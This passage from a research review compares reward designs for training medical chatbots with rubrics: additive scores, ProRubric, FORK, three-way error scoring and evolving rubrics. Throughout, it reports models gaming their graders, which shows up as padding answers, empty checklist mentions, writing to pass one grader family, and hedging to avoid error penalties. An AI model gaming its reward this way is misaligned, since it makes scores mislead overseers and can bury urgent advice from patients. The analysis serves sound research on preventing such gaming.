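Some researchers would trust the rubric over the judge. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) argues that an overall preference misses omissions, because a fluent clinical note can lack the one inference that matters. The models it tested met at least 87.5% of the criteria for format and style but fewer than half of those for reasoning and safety. The paper predicts that a preference comparison would miss this gap, but it does not test the prediction. The objection applies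 only partly to the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, because their rubric-free judges did notice that the base model's answers were less complete. The judges gave completeness less weight than the rubric did, and which weighting serves patients better is a medical question.

### What physicians could settle

No published study appears to have asked physicians to judge these pairs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion. They did not check the panel's judgments of which answer was better overall, and the reversal is based on those judgments.

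It is hard to predict which side physicians would take. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare models' answers, found that preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for rejected ones. After controlling for other features, length had no clear effect, but bold text and lists still did. Clinicians with these preferences might well choose the trained model's long answers. Physicians can also disagree with model judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a multicentre study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians diverged substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

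Even a clear preference would not settle which answers are safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers on separate aspects of clinical quality, and concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety. A useful study would therefore ask physicians to do more than pick the better answer. They could mark each error that would change the patient's care, note any missing critical advice, and say whether a worried reader would find the most important instruction in time.

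Such a study could be small. With three physicians judging each of 100 pairs, it would take 300 comparisons. If physicians preferred the base model on 78% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 86%, well above an even split. The errors they marked would be more useful than their preferences, because they would show whether the extra claims in the longer answers are harmless clutter or mistakes that could hurt someone.

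## Experiments that change only how criteria are combined

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Liu, He and colleagues tested whether it matters how a developer combines the verdicts on the criteria into a reward. They kept the wording of every criterion and changed only the formula. In medicine, the new formula undid about a third of the decline in answer quality. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the worse answers to faults that the rubrics leave out, but this result implies that those omissions are not the whole explanation.

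### Coverage rose while appropriateness fell

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts from RubricHub, the collection Mahmoud and colleagues had used. Each question's rubric had about 30 criteria. The researchers used an additive reward with no KL penalty and repeated the run with three random seeds.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the trained model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was measured with the full HealthBench rubrics, and appropriateness with HealthBench Consensus, whose 34 physician-validated criteria were not used in training. Each Consensus question has only about two criteria, so failing one lowers the score a lot. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters.

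The several-page reply to "My baby has a fever" shows how a longer answer can lose points on this measure. It failed the criterion against burying the advice to see a doctor. It also failed one that requires the reply either to ask for the facts that determine whether the case is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. Covering more topics doesn't help meet either criterion. In one of the trained model's answers, the emergency referral first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words, and a frightened parent may well have stopped reading by then.

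Liu and colleagues repeated the runs and tested the model every 50 steps on 300 questions. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Gao and colleagues had found that quality rises before it falls, but any rise here ended before the first checkpoint, so stopping training a little earlier would not have prevented the decline.

### What an edit to an answer is worth

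Before any training, Liu and colleagues measured what the additive reward would encourage. They took the base model's answers to 300 training questions, made one kind of edit at a time, and had the training grader score the results. On a scale where a perfect answer gets 100, the average changes were:

| Edit | Change in additive reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
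| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its content | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer should not change its score, so changes of about one point are probably noise. If so, a model could delete the most important sentence of its answer or recommend a needless test without measurably lowering its score. Naming an item earned more points than two criteria are worth in a rubric of 30 equal criteria, perhaps because the criteria overlap. The researchers classified 11.3% of the criteria as duplicates.

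This supports the argument that an additive score rewards easy points however little they help the patient. But the largest reward was for real content that nobody had requested. A model that follows these incentives will therefore write at length about relevant matters and also add empty mentions, and a stricter grader would stop only the empty mentions.

### Shorter answers, a KL penalty and new weights

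Liu and colleagues then retrained the model with other changes, to see whether something besides the addition of points was responsible.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive reward | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
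| Additive, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but regained only 1.1 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that greater length accompanied the decline but did not cause it. The evidence for this is good for answers of about 7,000 to 12,000 characters. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so the experiment does not show what additive training would do to answers of the original length. In the full set of medical results, all four trained models that averaged under 5,000 characters scored above 41 for appropriateness, and all but one of the models with longer answers scored below 39. Most of the models with short answers had also changed little from the base model, which could explain their scores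 just as well.

The KL penalty worked poorly at both settings. At 0.01, it removed most of the gain in coverage and left appropriateness almost as low as it was without the penalty. At 0.04, appropriateness nearly returned to its original level, but so did the rest of the model's behavior, and only a third of the gain in coverage remained.

Liu and colleagues tripled the value of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and subtracted a point for needless tests, but appropriateness did not improve. Ryu and colleagues also gained little by raising the weights of absence criteria. Both results suggest that developers cannot repair an additive reward just by adjusting its weights, although Liu and colleagues tried only one set.

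### Whether the fall depends on the grader

Two other graders also scored the additive model below the base model for appropriateness. With GPT-5.6-luna as grader, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training grader, it fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8, and coverage rose much more, by 17.7 points.

Part of that difference looks like exploitation of the training grader. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected a physician criterion, Doubao-lite accepted it 27.5% of the time for the base model's answers and 44% to 46% of the time for answers from the three additive runs. The model had apparently learned to write answers that pass with graders from the Doubao family but not with others.

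DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect substitute for a physician. When Liu and colleagues compared its judgments with physicians', it reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, against 0.65 for the average physician. It matched physicians on emergency referrals but did worst on response depth (0.45 against 0.57), the theme that matters most here.

Physicians also disagree about these criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 30.0% of cases about seeking missing context. This disagreement makes a single verdict unreliable, but it is unlikely to produce a 28-point difference between two models over more than 3,000 questions unless the grader has a consistent bias against long answers that physicians do not share.

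### Imitating high-scoring answers

Another result suggests that the training data was not at fault. RubricHub comes with example answers, each the best of six attempts according to the rubric. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate these answers, without any reward. Its appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and its HealthBench coverage of 35.1 was higher than the additive model's. In medicine, then, imitation scored higher than reinforcement learning on both measures.

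The researchers take this to mean that the data cause harm only once they become an additive reward. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the imitating model also learned from example answers, which a more capable model may have written. Still, the examples show that choosing answers by rubric score can be harmless when the selection is weak. By the best-of-*n* formula, picking the best of six answers moves the output distribution by less than 1 nat, whereas 300 steps of reinforcement learning can move it much further.

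Imitation lowered scores on other tests. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. A version with 8 billion parameters lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science.

### The same criteria with a different formula

Gunjal and colleagues had already compared the additive reward with *implicit* aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced their best overall results on HealthBench. They warned that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, but did not measure whether the sums made answers worse.

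Liu and colleagues tried implicit aggregation and a stricter version of the additive reward. For the stricter version, they sorted each question's criteria into a few groups without changing their wording, and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The table also includes their own method, ProRubric, which rewrites the groups.

| Reward | Appropriateness, 4B model | Coverage, 4B model | Appropriateness, 8B model |
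|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 62.5 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| All-or-nothing groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 40.9 |
| Whole checklist, one rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 47.6 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 45.8 |

Grouping alone regained about a third of the lost points in both models, 8.9 of 28.1 in the smaller one and 11.4 of 33 in the larger one. It did not reduce coverage. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the smaller model, the simple groups scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 22.4 against 20.3.

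The grouped criteria test the formula more cleanly than the single rating does, because a grader that rates the whole answer can also mark it down for faults that no criterion mentions, such as excessive length. The edit test suggests that this happened. Recommending a needless test lowered the score by 4.5 points when the grader rated the checklist as a whole, by 1.4 points under the simple groups, and not at all under the additive reward. The success of the single rating therefore also fits the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues, since such a rating can penalize some of the faults that the missing absence criteria would have covered.

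### How ProRubric works

ProRubric turns a checklist into between two and five *dimensions*. Before training, a language model assigns every criterion to one dimension and writes a short paragraph for each, stating what a good answer achieves. The paragraph includes a *failure clause*, a description of what would make an answer fail. During training, the grader gives each dimension a single yes or no. The reward is

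$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,d_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in G_k} |w_i|$$

where $G_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$ and $W_k$ is their combined weight. The verdict $d_k$ is 1 if the answer meets everything in the dimension and the failure clause does not apply. Otherwise it is 0.

One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, became four dimensions:

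| Dimension | Weight | Fails if, for example, the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

A passing mention no longer earns points by itself. In the edit test, naming an item raised ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero. Adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2.

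That last figure is disappointing for a method meant to stop minor points from making up for a missed decision. The car accident example suggests one reason, which is that points still add up across dimensions. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes everything else earns 174 of 233 points, a reward of 0.75. The emergency dimension also requires the instruction not to eat or drink, so an answer that sends the patient to hospital but omits this instruction gets the same zero for the dimension as one that says to rest at home.

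Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of ProRubric matter. Removing the explicit failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. Giving partial credit within each dimension made almost no difference (36.3), so they do not claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points alone.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the dimensions and graded the final answers, which might have favoured ProRubric. When another model wrote the dimensions for one run, appropriateness fell from 39.8 to 38.1, so any advantage is probably small.

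### The chest-pain example with groups

In the invented chest-pain example, answer A gave the critical advice to call emergency services and met two of the seven easy criteria, earning 16 of 31 points. Answer B omitted that advice but met all seven easy criteria, earning 21.

Suppose the critical criterion and the two easy ones that A meets form an all-or-nothing group, while the other five still count separately. A keeps its 16 points, but B fails the group and drops to 15. If a GRPO step included only these two answers, training would now make A more likely instead of B.

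The margin is one point, and it depends on a lucky choice of items for the group. If A had left out one of the two easy items in the group, such as a suggestion to note when the pain began, it would have scored zero, even though it told the user to call an ambulance. Under the additive reward, the same omission would lower A's score by 3 points. If the group had contained two easy items that A does not meet, A would have earned 6 points and B 15.

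A *gate* avoids this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* labels certain criteria as essential and gives zero to any answer that fails one of them or only partly meets two. Any other answer receives the ordinary weighted sum. If the emergency call were the only essential criterion, A would keep 16 points, B would get none, and A would again lose only 3 for leaving out an easy item. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a paper on a model for medical consultations, replaced a similar safety veto with a plain sum, and safety violations rose from 0.8% to 1.8% of answers.

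*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a finer version that maps which criteria depend on which others. For example, advice on what to tell the ambulance crew would count for little in an answer that never says to call an ambulance. Both designs require a developer to know in advance which criteria matter most, and a wrong label could have serious consequences.

Strict rules can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, gives zero for any failure on a safety-critical criterion, so models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and still scored zero. This rule is defensible for judging whether a model is safe to use, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer scores zero. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they merged all of ProRubric's dimensions into one. About two thirds of the groups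 then received identical rewards, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, although appropriateness held up.

### A second comparison, with a larger model

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, compares a weighted sum with a single overall rating in a separate medical training run. The run used a much larger model, with 31 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma family that had already been trained on example consultations. NAVER trained it for 200 steps with each reward, using rubrics written by another language model.

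| HealthBench Hard | Weighted sum | Single rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| Length-adjusted score | 3.82 | 31.94 |

Answers trained with the weighted sum grew to about twice the length of those trained with the single rating. The model also met 89.6% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, compared with 72.9% under the single rating. The NAVER team suggests that a grader giving one rating stops raising it once further details no longer change the overall assessment, while a sum still adds points for each remaining criterion the answer meets. The team chose the single rating for its model.

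The drop to 3.82 under the sum depends on the size of the length penalty, which on HealthBench Hard is 7.84 points per 1,000 characters above a 2,000-character reference. Based on the published scores, answers must have averaged about 8,700 characters under the sum and 4,400 under the single rating. At those lengths, any penalty above roughly 1.3 points per 1,000 characters puts the single rating ahead. HealthBench Professional's penalty of 2.94 points would give about 37 for the sum and 44 for the single rating. The penalty therefore affects the size of the gap much more than the ranking.

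The team trained most configurations only once, and a length adjustment does not measure whether the extra text helps or harms. The comparison therefore supports the claim that summing the criteria produces longer answers, but it is weaker evidence that summing produces less appropriate ones.

### What changing the formula left unsolved

ProRubric scores 36.8 on appropriateness, still 17 points below the base model, and its answers average 9,800 characters. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" met both physician criteria but ran to 5,277 characters. Liu and colleagues explain that the model still gains by adding material for one dimension after another. It loses less appropriateness than the additive model because more of what it adds is substantive.

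Judges who compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved the model. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the base model's answer in 33.1% and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%. The evidence that ProRubric beats the additive reward is much stronger than the evidence that it beats no medical training.

Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 gave a better compromise, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage with answers of 4,900 characters. The additive reward with the same penalty scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. Before running these tests, the researchers predicted that the two methods would differ in appropriateness by at least 10 points at a penalty of 0.005 and at least 5 points at 0.04. The differences were 11.1 and 4.3, so only the first prediction held.

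Adding a criterion also raised appropriateness, which complicates the claim that the criteria are not to blame. Liu and colleagues added the same criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the additive reward otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping, and coverage rose slightly. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its appropriateness to 43.1.

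The new criterion covers almost the same thing as the physician criteria used in the test, so some improvement was to be expected. The training grader also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the base model's answers that the training grader had marked as failing the criterion, and rated 52% of those verdicts unwarranted. Even so, the result gives both explanations some support. A developer can reduce the damage by changing the formula or by adding a missing criterion, and doing both worked better than either alone.

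All these tests scored single replies. When a parent sends a five-word message about a feverish baby, the best reply may be to ask the baby's age and temperature, and the value of those questions depends on how the chatbot uses the answers.

### Science, dialogue and writing

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in three other domains, using 200 prompts in each. In every domain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the same four general criteria, such as dealing with the main request first and avoiding repetition. The medical figures here therefore differ from those on HealthBench Consensus.

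| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Appropriateness after additive training | Appropriateness after ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medicine had the largest reward for empty mentions and the largest fall. Science also had a decline, so empty mentions are not necessary for one. Science criteria require things like a derivation, which a model cannot provide just by mentioning it, but the additive reward still gave credit for correct material that nobody had requested. Changing the formula without rewriting the criteria also helped much less than ProRubric in science, adding at most 3.2 points compared with 7.5.

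Why writing improved is an open question. The additive reward gave almost as much credit for unrequested material in writing as in medicine, so the reward alone does not predict the outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may work new material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end. The rubrics also differ, with 7 or 8 criteria per question in science and about 30 in the other domains. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

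## Experiments with rewards that charge for unneeded or wrong content

Answers stayed long even under ProRubric. In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues proposed FORK, a reward that penalizes every sentence the reader did not need and every sentence that is wrong.

### Recall and precision

The idea comes from search engines. *Recall* is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of found documents that are relevant. A search that returns every document in the library has perfect recall but is useless. Coverage, or how many of the wanted points an answer contains, is a form of recall. An ordinary rubric reward has no measure of precision.

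To measure precision, FORK first has a language model split the answer into sentences, leaving out headings, greetings and transitions. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, as usual, and then names the sentences that address each one. Every criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally. For an invented reply about a feverish baby, the credits might look like this:

| Sentence | Criterion it addresses | Credit |
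|---|---|---|
| "A doctor must see a baby under three months with a fever today." | Same-day visit | 0.5 |
| "A temperature of 38 °C or higher is a fever." | What counts as a fever | 1 |
| "Fever in such a young baby always needs a same-day check." | Same-day visit | 0.5 |
| "Fewer wet nappies can mean dehydration." | Signs of dehydration | 1 |
| "Thermometers come in several types." | None | 0 |

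The grader then uses the credits to set a threshold for this answer. A question that calls for a long list of steps can have a lower threshold than a simple question. At a threshold of 0.5, only the sentence about thermometers fails. The grader also removes repeats, including the later sentence about a same-day check. In a separate pass, it checks the facts and counts a sentence as wrong if it contains any false claim. If the three remaining sentences are correct, precision is 3/5, or 0.6.

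The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in an F-score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. At $\beta = 1$, an answer of 10 sentences, 8 of them good, with a recall of 0.5 has a precision of 0.8 and a reward of 0.62. An answer of 40 sentences, 12 of them good, with a recall of 0.7 has a precision of 0.3 and a reward of 0.42. The coverage reward would rank the longer answer first.

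The formula also changes whether one more sentence is worth adding. Suppose the rubric has 30 equal criteria and the 10-sentence answer gains a sentence. The reward rises from 0.615 to 0.646 if the sentence meets a new criterion and falls to 0.593 if it doesn't. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of meeting a new criterion is above about 43%, whereas under a coverage reward almost any chance is enough.

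A plain average of precision and recall would be a worse reward than the F-score. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, such as one correct sentence that covers a tenth of the rubric, has an average of 0.55 and an F-score of 0.18. An answer with 0.5 on both has 0.5 on either measure, so the average ranks it below the single sentence. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model on the average, its recall was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% under the F-score.

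### Results in medicine

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical prompts from RubricHub, the same model and data Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 scored the answers to 1,391 test prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's when it was not given the rubric.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length (characters) | Win rate (%) | Win rate on HealthBench (%) |
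|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| Coverage with heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Coverage with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 | 22.1 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
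| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in recall with answers less than half as long. Increasing $\beta$ to 1.25 raised recall to 35.8%, level with the standard reward, and precision was still 49.0%.

The standard reward did unusually badly here. Answers were limited to 2,000 tokens, and 9,195 characters is roughly that long, so many answers probably ran on until they were cut off. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong grader wrote 5,778 characters on average. When one person asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it, the model trained on coverage answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then started again in more detail, and repeated this until it reached the limit. FORK's 68.0% against the base model is therefore more informative than its large lead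 over the standard reward.

The gain over the base model came from completeness and safety. On the seven-point scales, completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06. Conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49. Factual correctness fell slightly, from 4.90 to 4.81, even though the reward penalizes errors, perhaps because the answers were 45% longer and had more chances to include them. GPT-5.4 still classified nearly half the sentences as unneeded or wrong.

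The reply about the cough from the model trained with $\beta = 1.25$ is typical. It is a single, organised answer and far better than the endless one, but it recommends dehumidifiers and, a few lines later, a humidifier. It also calls the nasal spray Flonase a prescription drug, although Americans can buy it without a prescription. The advice on when to seek urgent care is in the last paragraph.

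The judge was instructed to mark down padding and errors, which also favours FORK to some extent because the training reward is based on the same idea of a good answer. The judge, GPT-5.4, took no part in the training, so the model cannot have learned its particular mistakes. No physician compared the answers.

### What a model can exploit in FORK

FORK counts sentences, so a model can raise its precision by packing more into each one. A sentence with one needed clause and two unneeded ones counts as needed. Ryu and colleagues did not test for this, but one of their comparisons suggests that the size of the unit matters. They trained two models with a simpler version of FORK, which counted lines for one model and sentences for the other. The model scored by line could fit several sentences into each line, and it wrote 5,775 characters on average, compared with 4,312 for the model scored by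 sentence.

Omissions from the rubric also matter more under FORK. A useful sentence that no criterion mentions adds nothing to a coverage reward, but FORK gives it no credit, counts it as unneeded and lowers the reward. If the rubric writer forgot to ask for the baby's age, a model that asks for it loses points. Criterion weights do not affect the credits, so a sentence that alone meets a trivial criterion has a credit of 1, while four sentences explaining why the baby must be seen today have 0.25 each. The order of the sentences does not affect the reward, so a model can still put the urgent advice at the end.

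FORK depends on more grader judgments than a coverage reward does. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared their grader with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 of the base model's answers. The correlation was 0.72 for whether a criterion was met and 0.70 for whether a sentence was correct, but only 0.53 when they asked the grader directly whether a sentence was needed. They therefore infer whether a sentence is needed from shared credits.

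They checked the credits by deleting sentences from those 40 answers, starting with the ones marked unneeded. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they instead chose deletions by simply asking the grader which sentences were needed, recall fell steadily from the start. The test is a little circular, since the credits and recall both come from the rubric. A patient might have found some of the deleted sentences useful.

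### Simpler changes that failed

Ryu and colleagues tested whether they could get the same effect by adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be needed and the other that every claim be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%, probably because each criterion gets a single verdict for the whole answer. Once one padded paragraph has failed the first criterion, more padding doesn't lower the score further. A model can also fail both criteria and still score well on the 26 or so others, which reward added content. The two criteria helped more on HealthBench questions, where the win rate reached 18.5%, and a similar criterion raised appropriateness by 8 points in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. General criteria therefore help, but far too little to bring the model back to where it started.

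Raising the weights of the absence criteria, as described earlier, brought the win rate to 8.5%. Yang and colleagues tried another form of reweighting, which puts more weight on whichever criteria currently separate good answers from bad ones, but it did not help either. Late in training, their model averaged 27.0% on HealthBench Hard with this method and 28.2% with no remedy. They suspect that the method concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

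The overall preference reward worked nearly as well as FORK and is much simpler. The grader compares each new answer with one from the base model, considering the rubric, correctness and whether the content is needed, and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The preference reward's win rate was 65.4% and FORK's was 68.0%, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,391 prompts. FORK's advantage is its higher recall. The preference reward is also almost the same as the test, because both use a language model to judge whether an answer beats the base model's. A model trained this way learns whatever makes a grader prefer one answer to another, which earlier sections gave reasons to distrust.

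### How much the judge's prompt matters

Ryu and colleagues took their second comparison prompt from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) and applied it to the same models and answers. The table includes two variants of FORK. In one, the grader decides directly whether each sentence is needed and correct. In the other, it uses a list of question-specific faults drawn up before training.

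| Reward | Win rate with the prompt by Mahmoud and colleagues (%) | Win rate with the prompt by Rezaei and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 68.0 | 84.8 |
| Overall preference | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| FORK, need judged directly | 44.0 | 84.6 |
| FORK, faults listed before training | 20.7 | 88.6 |

The model whose grader judged need directly loses to the base model more often than it wins with one prompt, but wins 84.6% of the time with the other. FORK improves on the base model with both prompts. The advantage from sharing credits is 24 points with one prompt but 0.2 with the other, so the claim that sharing credits makes the answers better doesn't hold with both. The variant with faults listed in advance moves from last place to first when the prompt changes.

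The standard reward's win rate of 3.1% may also depend on the prompt, since it comes from the first one alone.

### A penalty for wrong claims

ConRub-Med (Zhu et al., August 2026) penalizes errors but not unneeded content. Under an ordinary rubric, an answer that gives the wrong dose and an answer that gives no dose both score zero on the dosing criterion. ConRub-Med's grader instead marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average of these scores.

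If a model has a 30% chance of stating the right dose and otherwise states a wrong one, guessing scores an average of 0.3 under yes-or-no scoring but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under three-way scoring. Leaving the dose out scores 0, so under three-way scoring, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is right more than half the time.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,166 prompts, mostly medical. Three language models proposed criteria for each prompt, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. In the full method, a judge breaks ties by comparing answers in pairs when all eight in a group have the same reward.

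| Training | HealthBench Hard | Average of six medical tests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.30 | 45.98 | 87.25 |
| Yes-or-no scoring | 32.71 | 49.26 | 45.29 |
| Correct, missing or wrong | 36.40 | 51.51 | 44.36 |
| Full method with tie-breaker | 38.98 | 51.76 | 74.68 |

HealthBench Hard, one of the six medical tests, accounts for nearly all of the improvement in their average. The full method gained an average of 0.4 points on the other five, which have fixed answers. The model learned to write answers that score well on rubrics but showed little sign of having learned more medicine.

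The last column shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The base model followed 87% of the prompts correctly, and the model trained with three-way scoring followed 44%. Yes-or-no scoring with the same criteria did equally badly, so the penalty for errors did not cause the drop. With criteria from a single language model, yes-or-no scoring left the score between 80% and 83%. The large drop therefore appeared only with the combined criteria, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why.

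The tie-breaker seems to have repaired most of the damage, which is odd because it affected only 90 of 15,456 groups. Each version had only one training run, so luck could account for much of the 30-point difference. In a separate run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method did not reduce instruction following.

Zhu and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the yes-or-no runs, which had higher training rewards than the three-way runs (0.780 to 0.802, compared with 0.751 to 0.753) but lower medical scores. This is weak evidence because the two rewards use different scales. An answer with eight criteria correct, one missing and one wrong scores 0.8 under yes-or-no scoring and 0.7 under three-way scoring. If the grader marked just 3% to 5% of criteria as wrong, identical answers would show the same gap in reward.

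Answer length is better evidence, and it suggests that penalizing errors discourages some padding. Near the end of training, answers averaged 5,223 tokens with yes-or-no scoring, 4,738 with three-way scoring and 4,481 with the full method. But 4,481 tokens is well over 3,000 words, and the length penalty in these runs began only at 6,144 tokens.

The safest way to score under this reward is to make claims that are hard to get wrong. The grader's instructions do not treat imprecision as an error, so a model risks less by writing "the dose depends on the child's weight" than by giving a number. The penalty also works only when the grader detects the mistake. In one training example, a criterion required a radiation dose rate of 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer gave that figure and another gave 7,690. The grader marked both correct on all seven criteria, but the tie-breaker caught the error.

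### Criteria that change during training

Another approach keeps the coverage reward but rewrites the rubric as the model's answers reveal gaps in it. In OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier one and turns differences that the rubric misses into new criteria. Some of these criteria, such as a requirement to avoid listing too many things, directly target padding.

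In its developers' own experiments on general and scientific questions, OnlineRubrics beat fixed rubrics written by people. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers to everyday requests, the win rate was 46.4% with fixed rubrics and 55.0% with OnlineRubrics. After a correction for length, the rates were 28.0% with fixed rubrics, 30.4% with OnlineRubrics and 28.2% for the untrained model, so most of the apparent gain came with longer answers. The medical test by Ryu and colleagues is consistent with this, since the model trained with OnlineRubrics wrote 8,736 characters on average and won 10.6% of comparisons.

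Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, argue that such methods compare the wrong answers. Two flawed answers may differ in ways unrelated to quality, and a grader without a good example can miss a new trick. Criteria also accumulate because nothing removes the bad ones. CARE compares the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the model's answer meets a criterion without real substance, the grader rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any answer that breaks a ban gets zero reward. Li and colleagues tested CARE only on general requests. In medicine, a mistaken ban could give a sound answer zero reward, and a weakness in the reference answer could carry over into the criteria.

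Some medical training methods also change the rubric as training proceeds. *MetaRubric* (2026) combines changing criteria with explicit checks that the answer contains the required information, and it improved on fixed rubrics across several medical tasks. *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses HealthBench conversations to train the model that writes the rubrics together with the model that answers. The Chinese developer Baichuan also changes its rubrics while training its medical models. Changing rubrics are harder for a model to exploit than fixed ones, but they also let a language model decide more of what counts as good advice, at a point in training when no physician is likely to read the new criteria.

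### Training without a grader

If training uses no grader, the model cannot exploit one. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a model scores much higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric first. The self-internalization gap also relies on this effect.

The method uses two copies of the base model. The *student* sees only the question and writes an answer. The *teacher*, which never changes, sees the question and the rubric. At every token of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gradually learns to write as if it had read the rubric, and no step produces a score.

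Across four small models and two medical tests, this method raised rubric scores by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. With a stronger grader, ordinary training did about equally well on the medical prompts, but its answers were longer (roughly 1,200 tokens versus 700).

The clearest difference was in false claims. GPT-5.4 extracted the medical claims from answers to 300 HealthBench questions and checked them from memory.

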